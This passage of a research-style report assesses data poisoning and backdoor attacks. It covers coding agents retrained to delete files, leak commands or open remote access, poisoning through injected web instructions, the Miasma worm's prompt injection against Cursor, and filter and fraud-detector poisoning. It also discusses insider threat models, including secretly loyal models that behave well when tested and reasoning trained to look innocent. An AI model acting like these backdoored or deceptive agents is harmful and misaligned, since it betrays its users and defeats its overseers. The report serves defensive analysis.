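The attack's success rate was zero at the end of all five runs with 250 documents, so the number that was enough in the gibberish experiment is not enough here. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the planted trigger still worked on 14 requests in 1,000 when the model had 32 tries at each. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower figure for 50,000 documents to chance.

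For the natural trigger on the largest model, the table includes only two tests, one with 250 documents, which failed, and one with 500,000, which worked extremely well. The number an attacker would need could be anywhere in between.

It also isn't clear whether that number would stay the same for a larger corpus. With 50,000 documents, the poisoning worked much better on the smaller model than on the larger one, even though larger models were otherwise easier to poison. The smaller model had trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so the poison made up a larger share of its training data. One run of each model is weak evidence, but it suggests that the number of documents isn't all that matters.

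Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because success rose with each increase in model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes, and results varied widely between runs. The middle model's average of 51.9% came from runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Commercial training also differs from this experiment in more than model size. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If the attack needs a 0.1% share, the attacker must supply about 50 million documents of the same length. If 500,000 documents are always enough, the attacker still has to get them through the developer's filters. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, about one success in 750 attempts, that would take about 375 million attempts. Commercial post-training is also much longer than the experiment's,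 which used 200 tasks in its final stage. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what happens to poison during "midtraining", an extra stage in which many developers now focus on high-quality text.

### Retraining a finished agent

An attacker who publishes an altered open-weight model avoids most of these problems. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who retrains a finished model on poisoned examples and releases the result. This is one of the routes that Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, three of whom also worked on *Kerkoporta*, warned about.

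Syros and colleagues retrained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and ran them in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. These are real harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. The trigger was in material the agent read during a normal task. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed afterwards, or opened the machine to remote control. An attempt counted as a success only if the harness ran the command and it had the intended effect, a stricter standard than looking for the command in a reply.

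The attack needed more poisoned examples to work on software projects that were not in the training data. Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 clean examples and added poisoned ones in proportion. They tested the full range of amounts on the version that leaked commands, using five well-known projects that the training data did not include. When the poisoned examples equaled 10% of the clean ones or less, the attack never worked on these projects, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. At 25%, the average success rate across the different attacks was between 32.7% and 63.4%, and at 50% it was between 84.1% and 94.8%. Further training of the smaller model raised its rate to 96.2%.

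Someone who controls the whole training run can easily use that much poison, but someone who slips a few examples into another company's dataset can't. The experiment is therefore better evidence about altered models than about poisoned datasets.

The attack carried over to other harnesses to some extent. The models learned it from examples made with Claude Code, where it succeeded 97% and 91% of the time. In Codex, which passes commands to the computer in a different form, it succeeded 37.3% and 63% of the time. The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to users of one harness by including in the trigger a tool that only Claude Code offers. The attack never worked when that tool was missing.

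Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary programming, so Syros and colleagues used a short period of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. This worked well for the smaller model, whose score on one set of terminal tasks ended above where it started. They report that the training recovered most or all of the loss, but for the larger model this is true only if tasks that ran over the time limit are excluded. With those tasks included, its score on a standard test of fixing software bugs fell from 54.3% before the attack to 47.3% after the repair. A user who compared the altered model with the original might notice that the altered one took longer to finish.

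These backdoors had a more useful weakness. The models wrote a note about the trigger in their reasoning before acting on it, so anybody reading the reasoning would have caught the attack. The researchers had trained the models to write these notes, and when they removed the notes from the training examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Attackers may be able to fix this weakness, since Syros and colleagues cite other work that trained a compromised model to keep its reasoning looking innocent.

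### Poison that an agent collects for itself

Companies often train a cheap agent to imitate recordings of a more capable one, known as the teacher. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Malice in Agentland* that this gives outsiders another way to poison the training data, even without direct access to it. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher follows them while the developer is recording, and the recording becomes a training example.

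Their agents handled customer-service requests and browsed websites rather than writing code, and the attack made them leak private information. After this training, the hidden instructions worked on the student agent in 100% of customer-service tasks, up from 17%, and in about 92% of web tasks, up from 41%. Some of that rise may reflect a more capable agent. The web agent completed under 1% of its tasks before training, and an agent that can barely use its tools will also fail at many of the attacker's tasks.

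Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attack in which a supplier slips poisoned recordings into a dataset. For the customer-service agent, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time, and 100 worked 97% of the time. The attack by Syros and colleagues failed with up to about 240 examples, but its test was harder because the coding agents had to act on the trigger in projects they had never seen, while the customer-service tests came from the same imaginary shop as the training data. An attacker who knows exactly what the victim's agent will be doing needs far fewer poisoned examples.

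In the last route, the victim took a model that already had a backdoor and trained it further on clean data. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and every time on web tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for finishing tasks made no difference, because an agent can finish the task and still leak the data.

Boisvert and colleagues tried screening the data with four guardrail models, which check text for signs of harm. The best one caught 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings with no false alarms but missed more than 370. The researchers expect that to be enough for an attack, since as few as 225 had some effect in another of their experiments, but they didn't train an agent on the recordings left after screening.

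### Attacks that leave the model alone

In June 2026 a worm called Miasma showed that attackers can harm users of AI coding tools without compromising a model. It stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines, then used them to put itself into other projects. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, it began with malicious packages (packages are ready-made components that programmers install from public collections). On 1 June the attackers poisoned 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat after hijacking its publishing system. The packages therefore carried genuine signatures, and checking those signatures would not have revealed the tampering.

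A few days later the attackers stopped relying on packages and used a stolen account to add files to a Microsoft project on GitHub, where many developers share code. The malware ran as soon as somebody opened a copy of the project in the AI coding tools Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Cursor, or in VS Code, a widely used code editor.

Only one of those four methods, the one used against Cursor, involved fooling a model. The attackers left a note telling the agent to run the malware as part of setting up the project, which is prompt injection. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have a feature that runs commands set in a project when a session starts, and VS Code can do the same when a user opens a folder. In those three tools, the malware would have run no matter which model the developer was using or how well it resisted manipulation.

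The worm may have infected far fewer than the 73 Microsoft projects that news reports suggested. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes all 73 as compromised, but Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026) describes a malicious change to one project, after which GitHub disabled 73. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had removed some projects while it investigated, had since restored them all, and had warned a small number of customers. Across the whole campaign, NSFOCUS counted more than 473 affected packages and other items in over 100 organisations.

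Prompt injection can also expose an agent's secrets without a worm. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub could reveal a project's passwords and keys when it processed text from strangers.

An attacker who has planted a trigger still has to get it in front of the agent, and anyone who can do that could use prompt injection instead, by writing instructions in the same place. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the planted trigger worked 1.8% of the time on a single attempt. The injections that Boisvert and colleagues tried on agents that had not yet been poisoned worked 17% and 41% of the time. The agents and tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but an attacker would need a good reason to spend months poisoning a model for a trigger that rarely works. One possible reason is that a string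 of odd characters contains no instruction for a filter to recognise.

### When a backdoor would still be worth the effort

Each route leaves the defender with something different to remove.

| Route | What the attacker has to do | What ends the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Put instructions where the agent will read them | Deleting or blocking the text |
| Malicious package | Publish or hijack a package the victim installs | Removing the package and replacing stolen keys |
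| Altered project files | Gain permission to change the project | Undoing the change and replacing stolen keys |
| Altered open-weight model | Persuade the victim to use the copy | Replacing the model |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Get enough documents into the corpus months in advance | Replacing or retraining the model |

An attacker has the most reason to use a backdoor when its trigger is part of the victim's everyday work. A company can't block a file path that its employees type every day without stopping them from doing their jobs. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the natural trigger worked just as well on file paths that weren't in the poisoned data.

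A backdoor can also remain a threat after stolen keys and passwords are replaced. Microsoft's durabletask project suffered two Miasma attacks 17 days apart, probably because nobody had fully replaced the stolen keys after the first. Replacing them all would have locked the attackers out. But if the model itself is compromised, a company can change every password and the agent may still leak the new ones the next time the trigger appears in its input.

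But the attacker can't update the model after releasing it. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, the model has memorised the script's address, so the attacker can rewrite the script but can't move it. Once one victim works out what happened, every other company can block that address, and the firm that registered it can shut it down. A backdoor that makes the model write flawed code or leak data through the victim's own email would not have this weakness.

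Most criminals would choose a worm like Miasma over a backdoor, even though a poisoned commercial model would reach all of the developer's customers, which no single package could do. Miasma got into more than 100 organisations without its operators having to poison a model, and they could see at once which attacks had worked. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants access to one careful organisation, can wait a year for it, and knows something about how its staff work.

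### What sandboxes and permissions would stop

The backdoor that Microsoft researchers planted by editing dormant neurons also targeted agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that after the researchers edited fewer than ten neurons, a change of date could make the agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

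According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents can spot such edits to a model's weights. The edits make large changes in a few places, whereas normal retraining changes weights throughout the model. To detect them reliably, a defender needs the original weights for comparison, and scanning the file for malware doesn't help.

Pogorelec also passes on Microsoft's advice to limit the damage by giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting which addresses they can contact, and asking a person to approve risky actions. This is advice rather than a measured result, but it seems to apply to the attacks described here.

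Restricting network access would help most against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues built. The agent could still produce the command, but the download would fail unless the attacker's address was on the approved list. The same restriction would stop a hidden hook from sending out a user's commands. It would do little against an agent that leaks data through a service it has to use, such as the approved email tools that Boisvert and colleagues mention.

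A sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but not what the user puts inside it. If the agent deletes the project it is working on, the user needs a backup. If the task requires putting the company's cloud password in the sandbox, the attacker can still steal the password.

Requiring human approval works as a safeguard only if people read what they approve. In the attacks by Syros and colleagues, the agent could send the malicious command alongside a legitimate one, then mention only the finished task in its final message. A developer who has already approved fifty harmless commands that morning could easily approve the malicious one too.

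None of these limits would catch a model that writes subtly flawed code. The flaw leaves the sandbox in code the user asked for, with the user's permission, and does harm on other people's machines. A company would have to find the flaw by reviewing the code. If the company uses another copy of the same model for the review, that copy will have the same backdoor.

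## Can poisoning enable fraud?

A fraudster can use poisoning to weaken a system that is supposed to catch fraud, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner or a bank's payment checks. Poisoning can also make a chatbot recommend something false. Spammers have used poisoning to attack spam filters for at least fifteen years. Manipulated chatbot recommendations became a national scandal in China in March 2026, although the sellers involved had probably not changed any model's weights.

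### How false reports move a spam filter

When a user marks an email as "not spam", the provider can use it as an example of legitimate mail the next time it retrains its spam filter. A spammer with enough accounts could mark their own messages this way, so that the filter is trained to let similar spam through.

A toy filter shows what happens next. Suppose it gives every message a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and draws its boundary halfway between the average score of legitimate mail and the average score of spam. It has 1,000 legitimate examples averaging 2 and 1,000 spam examples averaging 8, so the boundary is

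(2 + 8) / 2 = 5.

A new scam email scoring 5.5 goes to the spam folder. The spammer now uses hijacked accounts to report 250 old spam messages, each scoring 8, as "not spam". When the filter retrains, it has 1,250 "legitimate" examples with an average score of

(1,000 × 2 + 250 × 8) / 1,250 = 3.2,

and the boundary moves to (3.2 + 8) / 2 = 5.6. The same scam email now reaches the inbox, and so does every other message scoring between 5 and 5.6, whoever sent it.

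Spammers do try to poison email filters. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of user reports at a large web mail provider and detected 1.1 million accounts that criminals had probably hijacked and were using to vote "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described the same tactic against Gmail. Google saw at least four large, malicious attempts to skew its filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and Bursztein attributed such attempts to some of the most advanced spamming groups.

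Bursztein doesn't report how much extra spam got through. Google noticed the attempts, which suggests it could limit the damage, but companies are also more likely to write about attacks they have caught. Spammers have kept using the tactic, which is some evidence that it works, since hijacked accounts are valuable and have other uses.

The toy filter also shows why the spammers need so many accounts. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. With a limit of one report per account, a spammer with ten accounts would move the boundary only from 5 to 5.03. Bursztein also recommends comparing each retrained filter with the previous one on the same mail, and launching it only if it correctly sorts a trusted set of examples. A trusted set would catch a large shift in the boundary, but it might miss a small one if few of its messages are near the boundary.

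### Malware scanners

An attacker can also try to make a detector flag harmless inputs. The best-known case involves VirusTotal, a service where people upload files to see whether antivirus products flag them as malicious. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files for ransom. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, somebody had used a code-rewriting program to turn one original file into many variants. Scanners classified some of the variants as ransomware even though they didn't run.

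MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case, and PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which repeats the catalogue's summary, labels it an incident. The case is good evidence that somebody uploaded many odd files to a shared source of training data. It is much weaker evidence that the files damaged a model, because a scanner that recognises a broken copy of ransomware may be working as intended. To show poisoning, investigators would need to find a product that made more mistakes after retraining on the files. The motive is also unclear, since a thief would normally want scanners to flag fewer files.

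A recent laboratory attack gets malware labelled as harmless in training data, which is the kind of error a thief would want. Developers of new malware detectors need far more labelled files than people can check, so they often take labels from existing antivirus products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes how an attacker could alter a tiny part of a malicious file so that those products label it harmless. A developer who then collects the file also collects the wrong label. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the new detector.

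In tests with 13 antivirus products, the alterations changed the label from malicious to harmless 91% of the time on average. Detectors trained on the results made the intended mistake 92% of the time, although the poison for each target was only 0.06% of the training data, or 60 files in a collection of 100,000. This was a controlled experiment, and a real attacker would also have to get the files into the developer's collection. The VirusTotal case suggests that at least uploading them would be easy.

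### Payment checks at a bank

There is no publicly documented case of criminals poisoning a real bank's fraud detector. The most detailed evidence is a simulation in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023) by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection.

The attack begins with malware on customers' devices, which lets the thief watch each customer's spending and send transfers in their name. The thief also trains an imitation of the bank's fraud detector on other banking data. For each customer, the thief drafts a transfer that fits their usual habits, tests it on the imitation, and lowers the amount until the imitation accepts it or the theft is no longer worthwhile. The thief then sends the transfer through the real bank.

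If the bank's detector accepts the transfer, the bank adds it to the training data as a legitimate payment. After the bank retrains the detector, a somewhat larger transfer from the same customer looks normal, so the thief raises the amount and repeats the process. Unlike the spammer, the thief doesn't have to submit a false label, because the bank mislabels the transfer itself.

Paladini and colleagues simulated eight weeks of this against 30 customers at a time, using real transfers from an Italian bank and artificial frauds. These are the average results for the greediest of their three strategies, against detectors that retrained every two weeks:

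| Type of detector | Stolen if the thief knows nothing about it | Customers for whom it eventually flagged a fraud | Stolen if the thief knows everything about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | €65,107 | 91% | €347,093 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between two classes) | €349,876 | 57% | €1,029,231 |

The percentages apply to a thief with no knowledge, who still stole between about €2,200 and €11,700 per customer, depending on the detector. A thief with complete knowledge escaped detection entirely, but the researchers consider that scenario hardly achievable in practice.

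These totals don't show how much poisoning adds. They include the first round of thefts, which are ordinary evasion because they succeed before the bank has retrained its detector. In the simulation, customers also never notice missing money and call the bank, so they are protected only when the detector flags a fraud. In reality, a single complaint could freeze the account. It would also let the bank relabel the earlier thefts as fraud, so the transactions that would have poisoned the detector would instead help train it.

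The thief also needs a set of real bank transfers to train the imitation, and Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that such data is hard to get. They propose defending against the attack by training the detector on artificial frauds that resemble it. This sometimes stopped the thief completely, but it raised false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A bank would have to weigh delays to honest customers' payments against the risk of an attack that nobody has reported.

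An attacker who could change the labels directly would do more damage. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an insurance experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels reduced the share of frauds a detector caught from 88% to 47%. But outsiders can't usually edit an insurer's records, so this attack would require an employee or a break-in, and somebody with that access might find it simpler to approve the false claims. Testing the detector on old cases with trustworthy labels would also reveal a drop this large.

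### The wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, World Consumer Rights Day, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how to make chatbots recommend an imaginary product. Someone in marketing had invented a smart wristband for the programme, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement" sensors and a battery that supposedly performed like a black hole. Commercial software turned these specifications into articles, some with invented customers and experts, and published them online.

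Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that little more than a dozen articles were enough to get chatbots to recommend the wristband. Within hours, two mainstream chatbots were recommending it to people who asked about smart wearable devices. Three days later, several were recommending it, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users still received the recommendation the day after the broadcast, although most chatbots soon began to explain that the product wasn't real.

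The demonstration is striking because people hadn't asked about the Apollo-9. They had asked a common question, so a few invented articles had to compete with everything written about real wristbands. The chatbots that repeated Russian propaganda mostly did so on obscure questions, where little else was available. But this was a single demonstration for television, with no published success rate. Nobody lost money because the wristband wasn't for sale, and a fraudster would also need a shop to take the payments.

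Real companies also buy this service. The Star mentions a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and then topped several assistants' lists of recommended brands. The seller had used AI to write articles and thousands of accounts to post them. This isn't necessarily fraud, since the boilers exist and may be good, but customers couldn't tell they were reading an advertisement.

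### Why the weights probably did not change

The Chinese press called the wristband trick "data poisoning". An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*, goes further and claims that marketing firms are poisoning training data. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the trade's name for getting a client into chatbots' answers.)

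The timing makes it very unlikely that the hoax changed the chatbot's weights. A new web page can do that only after the developer has trained and released another version, which normally takes months. A chatbot that searches the web can read the page as soon as a search engine has indexed it, so an effect within hours suggests retrieval poisoning. The quick correction also suggests this, since news reports about the hoax would have entered the search results too, and an operator could also block the product's name.

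Lian Yunbo, an engineer at a Chinese state research institute, makes the same distinction in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). Lian separates problems that arise while a model is learning from those that arise while it is gathering material for an answer, and compares the second kind to giving the model a doctored reference room.

The distinction also explains the companies' replies. Alibaba responded that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model, according to Cheng. That could be true, but it wouldn't help a shopper, who sees only the final answer. ByteDance went further and said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected.

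Invented articles could still end up in a later model's training data, which would be data poisoning in the strict sense. Lian warns of a cycle in which AI-written pages feed new models and produce a false consensus. The Apollo-9 is unlikely to create such a consensus because the scandal produced so many pages explaining that it is fake. A false claim about a less newsworthy product, such as a boiler, would be more likely to do so.

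A dishonest customer may be able to alter a model's weights more directly, through the feedback used to train it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes experiments in which an attacker used such feedback to plant false claims in a chatbot, much as spammers use "not spam" reports to mislead filters. Before the attack, the small model agreed with the false claims 34% of the time. With enough poisoned feedback, this rose to 80.7%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The effect became statistically significant with only 100 poisoned examples. Adding ordinary feedback did little to cancel it, probably because most of that feedback concerned other topics.

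Once a developer has trained on such feedback, deleting a web page won't remove the false claim from the model, and the claim will reach even customers who have search turned off. But the attack works only if the developer trains on customers' ratings without filtering out the bad ones. It also takes effect only when the next version comes out, so it would be useless to a seller who promises results this week.

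### A cheap service and a small fine

Chinese e-commerce sites sell three-month GEO subscriptions for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,800), according to the China Media Project. One seller told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a place in the top three on any AI platform.

Estimates of the whole GEO industry's size are less reliable. The Star quotes a market research firm that valued it at almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in China alone in 2025. Caixin Global quotes another firm that expects the market to grow 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031, which implies less than $2 billion in 2026. Both estimates presumably include companies that only help clients publish accurate information.

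China had no rules specific to GEO at the time of the broadcast. The national internet regulator later made "AI data poisoning" a priority in a campaign against misuse of AI, and local regulators have fined at least two companies under existing law. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026) describes the first case, in Beijing in June. The company had claimed a 49% market share and an overall score of 99.6 without any basis, and had placed these claims across the media to improve its own ranking in AI searches. In October a regulator in Shenzhen fined a small provider for mass-producing false rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

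Each fine was 50,000 yuan. A seller with 200 clients, each paying the lowest advertised price for three months, would take in 720,000 yuan, so the fine seems too small to deter sellers. The Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade had continued and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Sellers had begun using blander names for it, such as "source management".

Regulators can bring cases over invented rankings without proving that the seller interfered with a chatbot. Two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, 陈 and 朱 (2026), argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that inventing a ranking can be illegal advertising even if no chatbot repeats it and no customer believes it. Proving interference would be much harder, because the same question can produce different answers on different days. The scholars also point out that deleting the original articles may not be enough,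 since other sites may have copied them.

AI companies can rank their sources by reliability. The Beijing Youth Daily describes a system at DeepSeek that ranks government sites, registered company sites and central media highest and treats personal media accounts as high-risk. This would make mass anonymous posting less effective, but it would also make paid articles on respectable news sites more valuable. Sellers already buy such articles because they believe chatbots give them more weight.

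The China Media Project notes that Communist Party publications use the word "poisoning" for both fake products and hostile foreign ideas, so official warnings about poisoning aren't always about harm to consumers.

### Investors who ask a chatbot

In August 2026 Caixin Global reported that listed companies were also using generative engine optimization (GEO) vendors to influence what chatbots tell investors. An executive at a leading GEO company described meetings at which listed companies, their PR firms and GEO vendors prepare for an earnings announcement. The vendors find out how chatbots answer investors' likely questions, write material that supports the client's version, and publish it where the chatbots will find it. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter. Some clients also pay them to plant damaging information about competitors.

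The vendors promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the company's earnings will get the client's version. This sales claim would be difficult to check, because a vendor can ask a chatbot the same question many times and count the answers, but it can't see what investors ask in their own conversations. Caixin's report shows that companies will pay for this service, which is worrying in itself, but it doesn't show that investors have lost money.

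The wristband demonstration is much more relevant to this risk than the finding that 250 documents can poison a model, which Caixin also cites as evidence of how serious the risk is. The 250-document experiment was about a model's weights, not its search results, and a vendor preparing for next week's earnings wouldn't want to wait for a new model. The wristband demonstration also needed far fewer than 250 articles.

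Share prices are nevertheless a more promising target for fraud than wristbands. A false product recommendation earns money only if customers find a seller and pay. Someone who already owns shares only needs enough investors to believe false good news for a few hours, and can sell to people who have never used a chatbot.

### Cloned voices and phishing emails

Most fraud with AI doesn't need a compromised model. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a deepfake of her daughter told her that she was in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after hearing a clone of his partner's voice. The fraudsters needed only a sample of each person's voice or appearance. Poisoning the model that cloned the voice would have gained them nothing, because they could already choose the victim, the story and the moment, and they got the money straight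 away.

These frauds work because people have no widely accepted way to check who is calling them. The victims weren't relying on an AI system, so the fraudster had no model to compromise. Phishing emails don't require a compromised model either, since ordinary models will write them.

A spam filter is different, because it decides whether the victim sees the email in the first place. Suppose a fraudster sends a million phishing emails, the filter lets 1% through, and one recipient in 1,000 falls for them:

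1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10 victims.

Writing that is 10% more persuasive would add one victim, while skewing the filter to let 3% through would add 20. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the advantage of poisoning. The filter screens messages for everyone who uses it, so one change to its boundary makes every scam the fraudster sends them more likely to get through.

An alternative to poisoning is evasion, which means rewriting each scam until it gets past the existing filter. Bursztein describes underground services that test malware against antivirus products and disguise it until none of them detects it. Evasion is usually easier than poisoning because it doesn't require hijacked accounts or waiting for the filter to be retrained. Fraudsters gain more from poisoning when they send many different scams through the same filter over a long period, which may be why Google saw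 it from the most advanced spammers.

A manipulated chatbot has another advantage over a phone call from a stranger, because the victim has asked for advice, is often ready to buy, and sees the answer as neutral. But a fraudster can get the same advantage through retrieval poisoning, which costs a few hundred dollars, works within hours, and lets the fraudster change the false claim whenever the price or product changes.

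Shoppers can still protect themselves by looking for the product elsewhere before they pay, but not if they let an agent buy it for them. The agent could read a false review, choose the product and send the money before the shopper saw any of this, and the bank's fraud detector would register a normal payment from the shopper's own account.

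## What could a state, an insider or the developer do?

An intelligence service might want to get into one particular ministry and be willing to wait years, whereas a fraudster wants money soon and will take it from anyone. An AI company and its employees can change its model without getting anything past a filter. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider states the most likely attackers on the most advanced models, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They rank financial criminals lower because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort.

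Banerjee and Aarne divide these attacks into four kinds: degrading a model's performance, biasing its answers, planting a simple backdoor, and giving the model a secret loyalty. The first three are possible with existing models. A full secret loyalty would need a model that can scheme on somebody's behalf, and in June 2026 they judged that no model could do this yet.

### What inside access changes

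An insider, unlike someone who posts text on the web, can read the filtering code and write poisoned examples that get past it. An insider can also add poisoned examples to the post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies check less carefully than web text. A state can get the same access by recruiting employees or stealing their passwords.

Even a careful check of the data may miss the poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called *Phantom Transfer*, in which a model given a full description of the attack still failed to filter out poisoned examples. Banerjee describes another in which researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if both had started from the same base model. That requirement would stop most outsiders, but an employee could use a compromised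 copy of the company's own model to generate training data for the next version.

An insider could also replace the finished weights with a compromised set, without tampering with the training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using checksums to detect this. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The company would compare the running model's checksum with the one it recorded after training. This works only if the person who swaps the file can't also change the record.

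### Worse models and slanted answers

A state might degrade a rival's model to slow down its weapons research. Banerjee and Aarne think this is unlikely until AI becomes central to developing weapons, which they expect fairly soon. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and test each one, so they would probably notice a sudden drop in quality. An attacker would do better to degrade the model's performance on real work that the tests don't cover. Banerjee points out that even if the developer noticed the problem, it might struggle to find the cause.

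The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while showing operators normal readings. The nearest equivalent in machine learning would be a model that makes mistakes only in one kind of engineering calculation. This would be a backdoor triggered by a topic, and general tests would probably miss it.

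Biased answers could distort policy research and intelligence analysis, especially if every department used the same model. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this least, because testers can find a broad slant by asking many political questions. Removing the slant is harder because a developer can't easily trace it to particular documents among trillions of words, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

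### Reach and concealment

Simple backdoors could do more harm. A coding model could add security flaws to government software, or a military drone could refuse to attack vehicles with a certain mark painted on them. But the more often a backdoor activates, the more likely testers are to find it. If a random test prompt exposes it with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests expose it with probability

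1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows the result for 10,000 tests, assuming for now that testers recognise the backdoor every time it activates.

| Share of prompts that activate the backdoor | Chance that 10,000 tests expose it | Activations in a billion ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 100 |

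A backdoor can stay hidden from this many tests only if it activates on almost no requests. A hundred activations among a billion requests might still be enough for a spy, but only if they happen where the spy needs them, and a random rare phrase probably won't appear there.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest making a backdoor require two triggers at once, such as signs of American software and the name of a particular company. If the signs appeared in 1 request in 1,000, the name appeared in 1 in 10,000, and the two were unrelated, both would appear in 1 request in 10 million. But an American company's name is much more likely to appear in American software than elsewhere. If it appeared only there, the pair would be as common as the name alone, and 10,000 tests would have a 63% chance of exposing the backdoor.

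#### Planting the trigger by hand

Banerjee is more concerned about an attacker who chooses an obscure phrase and inserts it into software projects they have already penetrated. This removes the trade-off in the table, because the phrase can be almost absent from the tests but present in every request the attacker wants to affect. The number of penetrated projects then limits the backdoor's reach. If the attacker has penetrated 50 projects, and coding agents handle 200 requests a day in each, the backdoor could activate 10,000 times a day without ever having appeared in testing.

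An attacker inside a project doesn't need a backdoor if they can change whatever they like. But a junior employee or someone using a stolen account may only be able to make small changes that colleagues review. A reviewer would probably question an obvious security hole but let an odd variable name through. If that name triggers a backdoor in a coding agent, the agent writes the hole later, while working for somebody else.

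#### Flaws that testers see but don't recognise

The table also assumes that anyone who sees the backdoor at work knows what it is. For subtle flaws in code, *p* is really the product of two probabilities:

p = chance of activation × chance that the tester recognises it.

If a backdoor activates in 1 request in 100 and testers recognise 1 activation in 100,000 as sabotage, the chance *p* that a single test exposes it is 1 in 10 million. Ten thousand tests would activate the backdoor about 100 times but have only a 0.1% chance of exposing it. These figures are invented, but ordinary models write a lot of flawed code, so a tester has little reason to treat one more flaw as an attack.

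Testers could find such a backdoor by comparing how often the model writes flawed code under different conditions, as CrowdStrike did with requests that mentioned Tibet, but they would have to guess which conditions to compare. Banerjee doubts that a backdoor targeting all American software would go unnoticed. That seems right if the backdoor did something blatant, but less certain if it only made common mistakes somewhat more frequent.

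Banerjee also proposes running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the poison contains the trigger, this would test it without anybody having to guess it. It would be expensive, and the company would need to be sure that nobody had removed the poison from the data after training. It also wouldn't reliably catch backdoors like the one based on the Terminator films, whose trigger need not appear in the training data.

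A single activation could matter much more with more capable models. Banerjee imagines many agents that are built on the same model and exchange messages, so one triggered agent passes the trigger to the others. He describes this as a quick idea he hasn't fully tested.

### The case for worrying about secret loyalties

A model could be secretly loyal to a hostile state, an AI company's executive or some other powerful person. Tests miss a backdoor with a rare trigger if they don't happen to include the trigger. A model with a full secret loyalty could recognise that it was being tested and behave well, so running more tests might not help. Unless the developer discloses the loyalty, customers and the press may not know to object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that researchers should prioritise defending against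 secret loyalties.

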